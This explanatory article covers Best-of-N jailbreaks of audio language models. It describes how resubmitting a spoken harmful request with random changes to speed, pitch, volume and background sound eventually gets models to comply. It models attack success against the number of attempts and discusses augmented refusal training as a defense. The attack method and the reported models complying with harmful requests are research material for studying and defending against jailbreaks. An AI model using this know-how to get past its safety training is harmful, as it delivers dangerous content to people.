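# Training refusals on augmented speech against random-augmentation audio jailbreaks

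## The random-augmentation attack on spoken requests and the refusals it tests

An audio language model takes speech or other sound as input directly, whereas older voice assistants used one program to transcribe speech and another to process the text. Developers train audio language models to refuse harmful requests, whether typed or spoken, but a model that refuses a spoken request may comply when someone resubmits the same recording many times with random changes to its speed, pitch, volume and background sound. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) described and named this attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety training, and N is the number of attempts, of which only one has to work.

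One possible defense is to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on chosen examples, so that it refuses the altered recordings too. This is called augmented refusal training, because speech researchers call a change that keeps a recording's words an augmentation. It isn't obvious how much it would help. An attacker with thousands of attempts needs only a very small chance of success on each one, so a model might look much safer on a single try and still eventually comply.

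### From sound to answer

Most audio language models have three parts, as Wang, Jin and colleagues explain in their survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025). An audio encoder converts the sound wave, or a chart of its frequencies over time, into a series of vectors. An adapter compresses these vectors and maps them into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes them much as it would text and generates the answer. Developers usually train the language model on text alone first, and often freeze it or adjust it only lightly when they add audio.

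Some systems instead turn sound into discrete tokens, units from a fixed list that resemble the word fragments of a text model. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which tokens fit more easily into a language model, but continuous vectors preserve more acoustic detail. That detail helps a model tell a tired voice from a cheerful one, but it also means that background music or a change in pitch can reach the language model along with the words. Unlike typed text of a given length, which has a finite number of variants, a recording can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts in many ways at once.

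The speech model in *FireRedAudio* (2026) is a recent example of connecting an encoder to a language model through an adapter. The adapter starts with random values, so the developers first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the adapter, using 180 billion tokens of transcription data. This stage trains the system to transcribe speech accurately and does not cover which requests to refuse, so any refusals the combined system makes at that point come from the language model's earlier training on text.

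Less is public about the commercial systems. GPT-4o is OpenAI's first model to handle text, images and sound in one neural network. OpenAI says it trained the model on all three together, but it has not disclosed how sound enters the network.

### Refusals learned from text

Developers train a model to refuse during post-training, after it has acquired its general abilities. Broadly, they give it harmful requests and train it to prefer refusing over complying, while also training it to answer harmless requests so that it doesn't refuse everything. Much of this training material is text, so a developer who adds speech to a text model is relying at least partly on the refusals carrying over to spoken requests.

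Refusals often carry over from text to clear speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that when the company converted its text safety evaluations into synthetic speech, the model's output was safe in 93% of cases, compared with 95% for text. The card also mentions "anecdotal evidence" that low-quality recordings, background noise and echoes weakened the model's safety behavior, but gives no figures. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic speech might not represent real user audio, which can include background noise and cross-talk.

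Later comparisons of text and clean audio have had mixed results, so speech alone is not a reliable way around a refusal. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of tests for speech models, found that text safeguards "only partly carry over to speech" when the danger lies in the words themselves. On its safety tests, however, models did little worse with audio than with text, and Gemini-3-Pro refused more often on clean recordings (92.1% of the time) than in text. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to give more toxic responses to audio and Alibaba's Qwen2 to text, though the differences were small.

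A model's internal layout may explain some of this variation. The experiments in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) used a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity when it refuses a prompt and when it complies. In Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, the encoder and adapter place speech far from the boundary that text training created between requests to refuse and requests to answer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has no compressing adapter, speech and text overlap. These experiments studied the side effects of later training on harmless data, so they are only indirect evidence about altered recordings. But they make it plausible that a model could understand a distorted request and still represent it in a region that its refusal training never covered.

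### The Best-of-N attack on audio

The Best-of-N attack searches for such gaps by repeatedly altering a recording of one harmful request. For each attempt, a program applies a random combination of six kinds of change: speed, pitch, volume, added background noise, added speech and added music. It sends the result to the target model, and a second language model flags any harmful answer. If the second model flags nothing, the program tries a new combination, up to N attempts. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the target model answers at least once within N attempts.

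In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2025), Hughes, Price and colleagues had people read aloud 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for safety testing. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, the attack success rate was 59% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% on OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime API and 87% on DiVA, an open model from academic researchers. (The paper's introduction gives 72% for GPT-4o, a difference of one request.)

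People checked every answer that the judge had flagged. This guards against false positives in repeated attacks, where an imperfect judge scores thousands of answers and will eventually flag a harmless one. However, the team counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete. They report that most successes were comprehensive.

Repetition alone explains part of the attack's success, because a language model's output is partly random and the same recording can produce different answers. Hughes and colleagues therefore also resubmitted the unaltered recordings 500 times. After 500 attempts, the success rate with augmentations was 3 times the rate with unaltered recordings on GPT-4o and 4.75 times on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The attack worked better with speech than with text on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but on GPT-4o its success rate after 500 attempts was 71%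 for speech and 87% for text.

The 2024 percentages are weak evidence of how often any current commercial product would fail, because newer models have since been released. OpenAI introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026 (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*). In September it gave outside developers access to GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Google's Gemini 1.5 models also have newer successors.

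The weakness persists, at least in open models. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested ten of them on 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. The models complied with 7.1% of the unaltered recordings, and repeated random changes to the sound wave raised that to 22.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the models and requests were different and the changes included echo, compression and added silence as well as tempo, pitch and noise. Compliance was higher still, at 45.8%, when Feng and colleagues varied the speaker's accent, emotion, age and language. That goes beyond augmentation as the term is used here, since a translated request no longer has the same words.

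### One change at a time

Before developing the attack, Hughes and colleagues applied one kind of change at a time, over a wide range of strengths, to harmful requests spoken in a single synthetic voice. They tested the same six kinds of change that the attack uses, plus echo, and separately varied the voice's accent and tone. Across all the models and settings, the largest gain in success rate over the unaltered recording was about 5 percentage points. Very fast speech pushed the success rate close to zero, probably because the models could no longer make out the request.

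The authors suggest that ordinary audio changes may already be "well covered" by these models' training, and they conjectured from the small gains that applying several changes at once might be more effective. The first claim is a guess, since they could not inspect the commercial systems' training, and it leaves open what that training covers. Speech developers have long added noise and speed changes to their transcription data so that a system recognizes the same words in poor conditions, but this doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse a harmful request when the audio is noisy.

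The 5 points from the sweeps and the 59% to 87% from the full attack measure different things. The sweeps measured what one alteration does across the set of requests, while the full attack allowed thousands of different alterations for every request. When Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random combinations to all the requests on the two Gemini models, no single combination worked on more than 4% of them. Individually, combinations therefore look about as weak as single changes. Their advantage seems to be variety, since varying six properties at once produces an enormous number of distinct recordings, and different requests succeed with different ones. In a smaller comparison, drawing on six kinds of change also worked better than drawing on four.

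A defender therefore has no single bad combination to patch. Hughes and colleagues also found no link between the topic of a request and the changes that worked on it, which might have helped a developer decide where to concentrate. If single changes are already mostly harmless and no particular combination stands out, the natural next step is to train the model to refuse across the whole range of combinations, drawing them at random as the attacker does. The attack produces suitable training material, because every success is a recording on which the model should have refused and did not. In their conclusion, Hughes and colleagues suggest building "comprehensive adversarial training datasets" from what the attack finds, but they left the training to future work.

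### The curve that training would have to change

A single percentage is a poor way to judge such a defense, because the attack success rate depends on how long the attacker keeps going. Hughes and colleagues found that its growth follows a fairly regular pattern, close to what mathematicians call a power law, for reasons that have to do with how widely requests differ in difficulty. They fitted this formula to each model's results:

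−log(attack success rate) = *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ

The left-hand side measures how far the attacker is from complete success. It is zero when every request has succeeded and grows as the success rate falls. The constant *a*, the level, is that distance on the first attempt. The constant *b*, the slope, determines how quickly the distance shrinks as attempts accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves the distance, so the attack success rate is about 5% after one attempt, 22% after ten, 47% after a hundred and 69% after a thousand.

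Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on the audio models, the formula predicted the success rate at 7,200 attempts with an average error of 2.5 percentage points. The slope was similar for many of the models tested, across text, images and audio, but the level varied a lot. Developers had evidently made some models much harder to break on the first attempt than others, without much changing how fast the success rate rose with repeated attempts.

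Augmented refusal training might only shift the curve, so that the attacker needs a constant multiple of the earlier number of attempts to get the same result. It could also flatten the curve by making *b* smaller, so that each tenfold increase in attempts gains the attacker less than before. Or it could impose a ceiling, with some requests never succeeding however often the attacker tries. A developer who tests the trained model only once per request could not tell which of these had occurred. In the formula, the success rate on the first attempt depends only on *a*, so the test would miss a change in *b* alone. Nor can one attempt show whether a request would keep failing indefinitely.

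## Why success grows with the number of attempts

Each attempt in a Best-of-N attack has two random steps. The program draws an augmentation, which determines the recording the model receives, and the model then samples its answer. The model complies with a particular recording with probability *q*. The per-request success probability, *p*, is the average of *q* over all the augmentations the program might draw for that request.

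If every attempt uses a fresh augmentation, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

A request with a *p* of 1 in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 99% within 5,000.

This formula uses only the average chance of success. Suppose two requests both have a *p* of 1 in 500. With the first, the model complies with every recording 0.2% of the time. With the second, it always refuses 99 recordings out of 100 and complies with the remaining one 20% of the time. The attack would break both equally fast, although success on the first comes entirely from randomness in the model's sampling and success on the second depends mostly on finding the right sound. The difference would matter only if the attacker kept resubmitting one recording. The first request would then succeed as quickly as before,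 but the second would never succeed in 99 cases out of 100.

### Sensitivity to sound and randomness in sampling

Real requests fall somewhere between these extremes. Sound clearly matters, since augmentation raised the success rate several-fold over resubmitting the unaltered recordings. The augmented curves were also steeper on every model that Hughes and colleagues tested. When they applied the same augmentation every time in a separate run of 480 attempts, the success rate still climbed, but much more slowly than when the augmentation varied.

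Sampling also matters, because a recording that works once usually fails on the next try. Hughes and colleagues took each augmented recording that had jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash and resubmitted it 200 times. On average, a recording produced a harmful answer in 15% of the retries, but the median was only about 2%, so only a few recordings were fairly dependable. The equivalent averages for text and images were 30% and 25%.

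Even a 2% retry rate can be far above what a typical recording would achieve, so these figures don't show that the attack mostly waits for a lucky sample. Hughes and colleagues lean toward that view, writing that the attack exploits "system randomness" and doesn't discover reliably harmful patterns. The attack finds recordings in proportion to how often they work, so the expected retry rate for a request is the average of *q*² divided by the average of *q*. If all recordings of a request were equally effective, this would equal *p*. In the example above, the expected retry rate would be 0.2% for the first request and 20% for the second. Suppose a request needed around 1,000 attempts, which suggests a *p* of roughly 0.1%. If the recording that finally succeeded works 2% of the time, it is about 20 times as effective as the average recording but still fails 49 times out of 50. The attack then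 needed both an unusually effective recording and a lucky sample.

Changing the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, is another way to separate the effect of the augmentations from that of random sampling. At temperature 0 the model picks the most likely continuation every time, apart from small variations caused by rounding and by how the provider spreads the computation across machines. On text models, moving from temperature 1 to 0 lowered the attack success rate by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). The attack would have nearly stopped working if it depended only on random sampling. The drop was larger for audio, in runs of 1,200 attempts. Hughes and colleagues suggest that commercial systems may filter incoming audio heavily, which would weaken the augmentations and make the attack depend more on random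 sampling. They couldn't inspect those systems, so this is a guess.

Small changes to a successful recording show how finely *q* varies with the sound. These tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, on which the original successful files worked in 14.57% of retries:

- Regenerating a file with the same augmentation lowered the figure to 9.66%. The software that changes the speed is slightly random, so more than half of the values in the new sound wave differed a little from the old ones, although the two files sounded identical to a person.
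- Adding a spoken "please" at the start and "thanks" at the end lowered it to 2.45%.
- Speeding up the original speech by 10% before applying the same augmentation cut it by a factor of ten.

Some decline is expected, since the attack selected these recordings for being unusually effective and any altered version loses part of that advantage. But surprisingly small alterations were enough to cause the decline. The model can sometimes comply with a recording yet almost always refuse a slightly altered version of it.

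A successful augmentation also doesn't carry over well from one request to another. No random combination worked on more than 4% of requests. Hughes and colleagues also tried a more systematic search, which stacked the most promising single changes, but its best result was only slightly better, at 5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then trained simple classifiers to predict whether an attempt would succeed from its augmentation settings and an encoding of the original speech. The best classifier scored 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The low score isn't surprising, because many recordings labeled as successes would have been refused on the next try.

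### Easy and hard requests

The attack success rate is an average over many requests, which vary enormously in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues estimated *p* directly for each request by applying the same 480 augmentations to all of them and counting how many worked. For requests read by human speakers, difficulty on Gemini 1.5 Flash correlated at 0.58 with difficulty on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a request that is hard on one model tends to be hard on the other. Rankings of difficulty also agreed across most of the text models.

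The number of attempts needed to break a request often varied by several orders of magnitude. Within a run, the successes were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many requests were broken between the 10th and 100th attempts as between the 100th and 1,000th. Difficulty increased gradually, with no clear division between easy and hard requests.

This spread explains why the average success rate across requests can rise slowly even though each request's chance of total failure decays exponentially. For a single request, every further attempt multiplies that chance by the same factor, 1 − *p*. The power law fitted to the attack success rate is far slower, since the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for each similar-sized step.

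Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) posed and answered this question in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They plotted each request separately using the text results from the original Best-of-N experiments, which several of them had worked on. They did the same for each of 128 mathematics problems that small language models had attempted 10,000 times. In both cases, the individual curves were exponential, but the average success rate followed a power law.

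For example, suppose a third of the requests are easy, with a *p* of 0.1, a third are medium, with a *p* of 0.003, and a third are hard, with a *p* of 0.0001.

| Attempts | Easy | Medium | Hard | All requests | −log(success rate), all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 3.4% | 3.37 |
| 10 | 65% | 3% | 0.1% | 22.7% | 1.48 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 26% | 1% | 42.3% | 0.86 |
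| 1,000 | 100% | 95% | 9.5% | 68.2% | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 87.7% | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.00002 |

Up to 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase cuts the last column to between a third and three-fifths of its previous value. A power law with a slope *b* of 0.3 would halve it each time, so the column follows a power law fairly closely, although no group of requests does so on its own. The early gains come mostly from the easy requests. Once those are used up, the gains come from the medium requests and then from the hard ones.

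Variation in *p* among requests helps the defender against repeated attempts. If every request had the average *p* of 3.4%, the attack would succeed on 97% of them within 100 attempts, instead of 42%, even though the success rate on the first attempt would still be 3.4%.

By the last row, the attack has succeeded on nearly all of the hard group too, so no group remains to slow the average's fall, and the value in the final column drops by a factor of several thousand. Three groups can approximate a power law only over a limited range. For the pattern to continue indefinitely, there must always be still harder requests.

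### The condition for a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues proved exactly how many hard requests this takes. Let *f*(*p*) be the density of requests at each value of *p*, so that a high density near zero means many requests that almost never succeed. Their result concerns the shape of this density as *p* approaches zero:

if *f*(*p*) ≈ *C* × *p*ᵇ⁻¹ near zero, then −log(attack success rate) ≈ *C* × Γ(*b*) × *N*⁻ᵇ for large *N*

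Here *C* is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, whose value is fixed for a given *b*. The same *b* therefore describes both the slope of the curve and the shape of the distribution. Conversely, if the curve follows a power law with slope *b* for large N, the density must behave like *p*ᵇ⁻¹ near zero, provided that it is reasonably smooth there and that no share of the requests has a *p* of exactly zero. If some share of the requests could never succeed, the success rate would level off below 100%.

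After N attempts, almost all requests with a *p* well above 1/N have succeeded, and almost all those with a *p* well below 1/N have failed. The share still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with a *p* below 1/N. Integrating a density of *C* × *p*ᵇ⁻¹ from zero to 1/N gives (*C*/*b*) × *N*⁻ᵇ, which is a power law in N. The theorem's full proof replaces this sharp cutoff with the actual gradual one, which changes 1/*b* to Γ(*b*). When the success rate is close to 100%, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the share still unbroken.

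A slope of 1 means that the density levels off at a positive value as *p* approaches zero. The slopes that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for text models were much lower, between about 0.26 and 0.49, which means that the density rises steeply as *p* approaches zero. With a slope of 0.3, half of the requests with a *p* below 1 in 1,000 also have a *p* below 1 in 10,000, and half of those have a *p* below 1 in 100,000. The attack slows down because so many of the remaining requests have a very small *p*.

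The long-run effect of a spread in difficulty depends only on the hardest requests, those with the lowest *p*. If *p* is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the average failure rate follows a power law with a slope of 1. If *p* has a positive minimum, the average failure rate eventually decays exponentially, however wide the range, whether *p* is spread evenly on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

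The theorem applies only partly to the audio results. It describes what happens for large N, when few requests remain unbroken. DiVA nearly meets this condition, since the negative logarithm of its 87% success rate is 0.14, close to the 0.13 of requests left unbroken. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 59%, the corresponding figures are 0.53 and 0.41, so much of its measured curve also depends on easier requests, which the theorem doesn't cover. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed only text attacks, although nothing in the mathematics is specific to text. The attempts weren't quite independent either, because the attack ran in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, though Schaeffer and colleagues consider the correction for this minor.

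The theorem does explain one exception. When Hughes and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open text model from Meta, the attack's success rate rose faster than any power law allows. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack broke this model on every request within the permitted number of attempts. The model therefore had no group of nearly impossible requests to make the average success rate follow a power law.

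This is plausible, but the evidence is somewhat unclear. Hughes and colleagues report a success rate of 94%, not 100%, for what appears to be the same model. The difference may come from their human review, which overturned some of the automatic judge's verdicts. The attack had stopped as soon as the judge flagged an answer, so those requests never got their remaining attempts. Hughes and colleagues warn that this produced a false plateau in the model's final curve.

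### The barrier model

The theorem establishes what a power law requires, but not whether real requests meet the requirement. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that they don't, and that the attack success rate only resembles a power law over a limited range. His alternative borrows from the physics of chemical reactions, in which a molecule must get over an energy barrier before it can react, and its chance of doing so falls exponentially with the barrier's height. In the model, a harmful answer has to get past two barriers:

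*q* = e^(−α − η/*T*), with a maximum of 1

The first barrier, α, is a property of the request and doesn't change with the augmentation. The second, η, takes a new random value with each augmentation. These values follow an exponential distribution, so most are fairly low and a few are very high. The distribution's rate, β, is also a property of the request. When β is large, the second barrier is usually low, so almost any augmentation gets past it. *T* is the sampling temperature.

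Averaging *q* over the augmentations gives the per-request success probability:

*p* = e^(−α) × β*T* / (1 + β*T*)

Five numbers then describe how a given model responds to a given kind of augmentation. Four are the averages and spreads of α and log β across requests. The fifth is the correlation between α and log β, because requests with a high first barrier may tend to have a high or low second one.

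The two barriers correspond roughly to the two imaginary requests at the start of this section. Biroli fitted the model to five open text models, two of which show the contrast. At the noise levels he used, and as scored by his automatic judge, a typical request had a *p* of around 5% on Google's Gemma 2 9B and 6% on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma, nearly all the resistance came from α, so one augmentation was about as good as another and success depended mostly on sampling. On Llama, most of the resistance came from η, so it mattered much more which augmentation the attacker drew.

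Biroli assumes that α and the logarithm of β follow bell curves across requests, and his estimates for individual requests fit this well. The logarithm of *p* then approximately follows a bell curve too. The density of *p* therefore falls faster than any power of *p* as *p* approaches zero, so no fixed *b* satisfies the condition for a power law. Instead, the slope keeps increasing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. When requests differ widely in difficulty, the increase is gradual, and over a short range the curve can easily be mistaken for a power law.

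To test this, Biroli first used two of the models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct. He gave each model 100 augmentations of each of 400 harmful requests and collected 300 answers to every augmented request. He fitted the five numbers to these results and then ran a separate attack with 10,000 augmentations. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the slope rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A stricter judge gave lower slopes, but they rose in the same way, from 0.13 to 0.65.

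The barrier model also extrapolated better. Beyond the first 100 attempts, its predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, or less with stricter judging. A fitted power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge. Biroli compared his results with the method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which assumes a distribution of *p* that gives an exact power law. That method was off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9.

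The original experiments offer some support for a drifting slope. Hughes and colleagues noticed that the curves for some models, including GPT-4o, bent slightly downward, which they described as better than power-law scaling. Their forecasts also tended to underestimate the final success rate on the models that were easiest to break, as expected if the slope was increasing. However, they offer another explanation for the low forecasts, which is that their method treated any request that had not yet succeeded as one that never would. This biases the estimates in the same direction.

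Biroli also looked for the second barrier inside the models. If each augmentation sets a barrier, its height should be detectable before the model starts to answer. On the smaller Qwen model, a linear readout of the internal activity at the end of the augmented request explained 69% of the variation in how well different augmentations of the same request worked. He then slightly adjusted the random noise in selected augmentations to move this readout up or down by about its normal variation. The share of answers judged harmful rose from 5.6% to 16.4% in one direction and fell to 2.2% in the other, while changes of similar size in random directions had almost no effect. This result is much clearer than what Hughes and colleagues found in audio, but Biroli had access to the model's internals and measured each augmentation's success rate over hundreds of answers, while Hughes and colleagues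 had only single successes and failures.

None of these tests involved speech. Biroli tested language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He mostly added random noise to the numerical representation of the text, and ran one check with scrambled characters. He expects the model to hold for any augmentation the attacker draws independently each time, which would include random changes to a recording, but he tested only those two kinds.

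The model is also less reliable at very low temperatures. Its predictions worked well between 0.5 and 1.5, the range he checked. As *T* approaches zero, though, the formula for *p* also goes to zero, which means the attack should stop working. Hughes and colleagues found that, at least on text, it remained effective at temperature 0. The barrier picture is probably best treated as a good description of ordinary sampling, not as a literal account of how a model comes to comply.

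For audio, the evidence doesn't yet favor either form. The power law's forecasts for audio were accurate, but they reached only from 1,000 attempts to 7,200, and a slowly changing slope would be hard to notice over such a short range. Treating *b* as the slope over a stated range of attempts is therefore safer. If Biroli is right, two models with the same distribution of difficulty could appear to have different slopes just because one was measured over 100 attempts and the other over 10,000.

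### The dispute over exponential growth

A separate disagreement concerns the far end of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that it can change from a power law into something much faster. They studied prompt injection, here meaning a specially crafted string of text that the attacker adds to a request to make a harmful answer more likely. The attacker then samples many answers to the same text, with no random augmentation. Without an injected string, the share of requests still unbroken fell as a power law. With a strong one, the results on several small open models fitted a formula with an extra exponential factor:

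share still unbroken ≈ constant × *N*⁻ᵇ × e^(−μ*N*)

Their explanation again concerns the hardest requests. Without injection, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, which makes μ zero and leaves an ordinary power law. A strong injection gives every request a minimum chance of success, and μ is approximately equal to that minimum when it is small. The exponential factor matters little at first but dominates once N is well above 1/μ. If the minimum is 1 in 1,000 per attempt, almost every request will succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts.

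Halder and colleagues connect this to a simplified model from the physics of disordered materials. In it, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and an injected string shifts probability toward the unsafe clusters. Some requests stay almost perfectly safe under a weak shift, but none do under a strong one. They found that the outcome depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training. Under injection, results for the small Llama 3.2 3B clearly departed from a power law, but those for a stronger commercial model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, did not.

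Biroli offers a more mundane explanation, that the curve ends in an exponential because the list of test requests is finite. Any finite list has a hardest request. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the average failure rate depends only on that request, and the failure rate for a single request always decays exponentially with the number of attempts. This happens in the last row of the table above, where the test has run out of hard requests but no request has become easier.

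His own data show the effect. On the smaller Qwen model, the curve followed the barrier model for about 100 attempts and then dropped sharply, at about the point where even the hardest of the 400 requests could be expected to have succeeded once. When he recalculated the curve for random subsets, the drop came earlier for small subsets and later for large ones. If the drop came from a minimum chance of success that applied to every possible request, it would not move this way as the list grew.

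Mistakes by the judge can produce the same shape. Biroli labeled 500 of that model's answers by hand and estimated that only 14% of the answers his main judge had flagged were harmful. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that this judge alone had flagged were harmful. The judge wrongly flagged an average of about 1.4% of the answers to these requests, so even the hardest appeared to have a *p* of about 0.9%, although the model may practically never have complied. With the stricter judge, the drop had still not appeared after 10,000 attempts.

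This doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. Biroli shows that a short list can produce an exponential end under random noise, but he didn't repeat their injection experiments, and he claims only that the reported crossover is "consistent with" a finite list. A well-chosen injected string could still raise the chances of every request at once. Their result for the stronger model is also inconclusive. Its requests may have no minimum chance of success, as they propose, or they may be so hard that the test ended before reaching the last of them. Repeating the injection experiments with several times as many requests would help separate the two explanations. The point at which the curve drops should stay where it is if the minimum is real and move outward if it is not.

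The audio experiments are still far from this stage. At the end of the attack, between 13% and 41% of the requests remained unbroken, depending on the model. No one has measured the curve for speech beyond the point where many hard requests remain.

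## Three ways training could change the curve

Augmented refusal training can lower the attack success rate only by lowering *p*, the success probability for each request, so its effect on the curve depends on which probabilities it lowers and by how much. If training cuts every *p* by the same factor, the curve shifts. If it cuts the smallest probabilities by the largest factors, the curve flattens. If it reduces *p* to zero for some requests, the curve levels off at a ceiling. Real training would probably combine these effects, but they are easier to work out separately, and their consequences differ greatly for an attacker with a lot of time.

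The same example will do for all three. Hughes and colleagues broke 59% of the spoken requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro within 7,200 attempts. Suppose that the slope *b* is 0.3, an illustrative value within the range fitted for text models. The level *a* must then be about 7.58:

−log(attack success rate) = 7.58 × *N*⁻⁰·³

This gives a success rate of 15% at 100 attempts, 59% at 7,200 and 89% at a million. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the audio experiments. The formula also gives 0.05% for a single attempt, but that figure is unreliable because Hughes and colleagues left out the first five data points when they fitted curves of this kind. It is safer to think of *a* as setting the height of the curve over the fitted range.

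### Shift

Suppose training divides every *p* by the same number, *c*. The chance that all N attempts at a request fail is now (1 − *p*/*c*)ᴺ. When *p* is small, this is almost the same as the old chance of failure after N/*c* attempts. The attack therefore gets as far in N attempts as it used to get in N/*c*, and the formula becomes

−log(attack success rate) = *a* × (*N*/*c*)⁻ᵇ = (*a* × *c*ᵇ) × *N*⁻ᵇ

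The slope stays the same and the level, *a*, is multiplied by *c*ᵇ. In the example, a tenfold shift roughly doubles *a*, because 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. The success rate falls to 2% at 100 attempts, 35% at 7,200 and 79% at a million. The attacker needs 72,000 attempts to get back to 59%.

The approximation is a little off for easy requests. If *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.05, an attacker needs about 14 attempts for an even chance of success, instead of one. These requests matter less as N grows.

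A filter that blocked nine out of ten attempts at random would have the same effect as this training, because it would also divide every *p* by ten. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* derives a similar result for a stream of prompts in which only some are harmful. For large N, the curve keeps its slope, and N is multiplied by the share of prompts that are harmful.

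Training can shift the curve even if it helps with some requests more than others. Suppose it divides *p* by 100 for a randomly chosen half of the requests and leaves the rest unchanged. If the original curve follows a power law, the new one eventually has the same slope, and *a* is multiplied by the average of *c*ᵇ over all the requests. With a slope of 0.3, this is equivalent to a shift of about 21-fold. The slope changes only if the benefit depends on how hard a request already was.

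The basic argument for a shift doesn't depend on a power law, but if the slope rises with the number of attempts, as Biroli found, a shift can look like flattening. On his larger Qwen model, the slope was 0.49 at 100 attempts and 0.74 at 1,000. After a tenfold shift, the slope at 1,000 attempts would be 0.49. A developer who compared slopes there would see a drop of a third, even though training had helped every request equally.

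### Flattening

The curve flattens only if hard requests gain more than easy ones. A simple model of this replaces each *p* with *p*ᵍ, where *g* is greater than 1. If *g* is 2, a request with a *p* of 1 in 10 goes to 1 in 100, a tenfold improvement, while a request with a *p* of 1 in 1,000 goes to 1 in a million, a thousandfold improvement.

The requests that survive N attempts are still roughly those with a success probability per attempt below 1/N. After training, that probability is *p*ᵍ, so the old *p* was below 1 divided by the *g*-th root of N. The attack therefore gets about as far in N attempts as it used to in the *g*-th root of N. With *g* equal to 2, 10,000 attempts now achieve what 100 did before, and a million what 1,000 did. Putting the *g*-th root of N into the original power law gives a new slope of *b*/*g*.

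Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem gives the same slope and also the change in level. When *b* is 0.3 and N is large, squaring every *p* raises *a* by only about 4%, so nearly all the benefit comes from the change in slope.

Squaring every *p* would also reduce success at small budgets. To isolate the effect of the slope, the example halves *b* to 0.15 but keeps the success rate at 100 attempts at 15%, which amounts to multiplying each *p*² by a constant. Taken literally, the constant would make the easiest requests easier to jailbreak than before training, but at large N the curve depends on the hard ones. The success rate is then 37% at 7,200 attempts and 62% at a million, compared with 59% and 89% before training.

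Training could also do the opposite and lower the attack's success rate mainly on easy requests. This is plausible because a developer who collects training material by running the attack will find successes on easy requests first. In the previous section's example, three equal groups of requests had a *p* of 0.1, 0.003 and 0.0001. Suppose training makes the easy group as hard as the medium one and doesn't change the other two. Success within ten attempts falls from 23% to 2%, which looks like a large improvement. Success within 10,000 attempts stays at 88%, because that many attempts still break the easy and medium groups, and the hard group hasn't changed.

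### Ceiling

*Statistical Estimation* represents a ceiling by giving a share of "unbreakable" requests, written π, a *p* of exactly zero. If these are a random selection of all the requests, then

attack success rate after training = (1 − π) × attack success rate before training

The success rate approaches 1 − π, where π is the fraction of requests that become immune. If half the requests in the example become immune, the success rate is about 7% at 100 attempts, 30% at 7,200 and 44% at a million, and it can never pass 50%. On the usual logarithmic plot, the curve flattens out because the negative logarithm of the success rate can't fall below 0.69, its value at 50%.

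At budgets that people can test, the attack's success rate depends heavily on which half becomes immune. Success at 7,200 attempts could still be close to 50% if it is the hardest half, because the attack had broken few of those requests anyway, but could be as low as 9% if it is the easiest half. The ceiling is 50% in both cases. A single measurement at 7,200 attempts is therefore not enough to locate the ceiling or to establish that there is one. A shift of about 15-fold would also produce the 30% in this example.

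### How a short test can pick the wrong defense

The following table compares the three imaginary defenses with the untrained model.

| Attempts per request | No extra training | Tenfold shift | Halved slope | Random half immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 2% | 15% | 7% |
| 7,200 | 59% | 35% | 37% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 39% | 39% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 89% | 79% | 62% | 44% |

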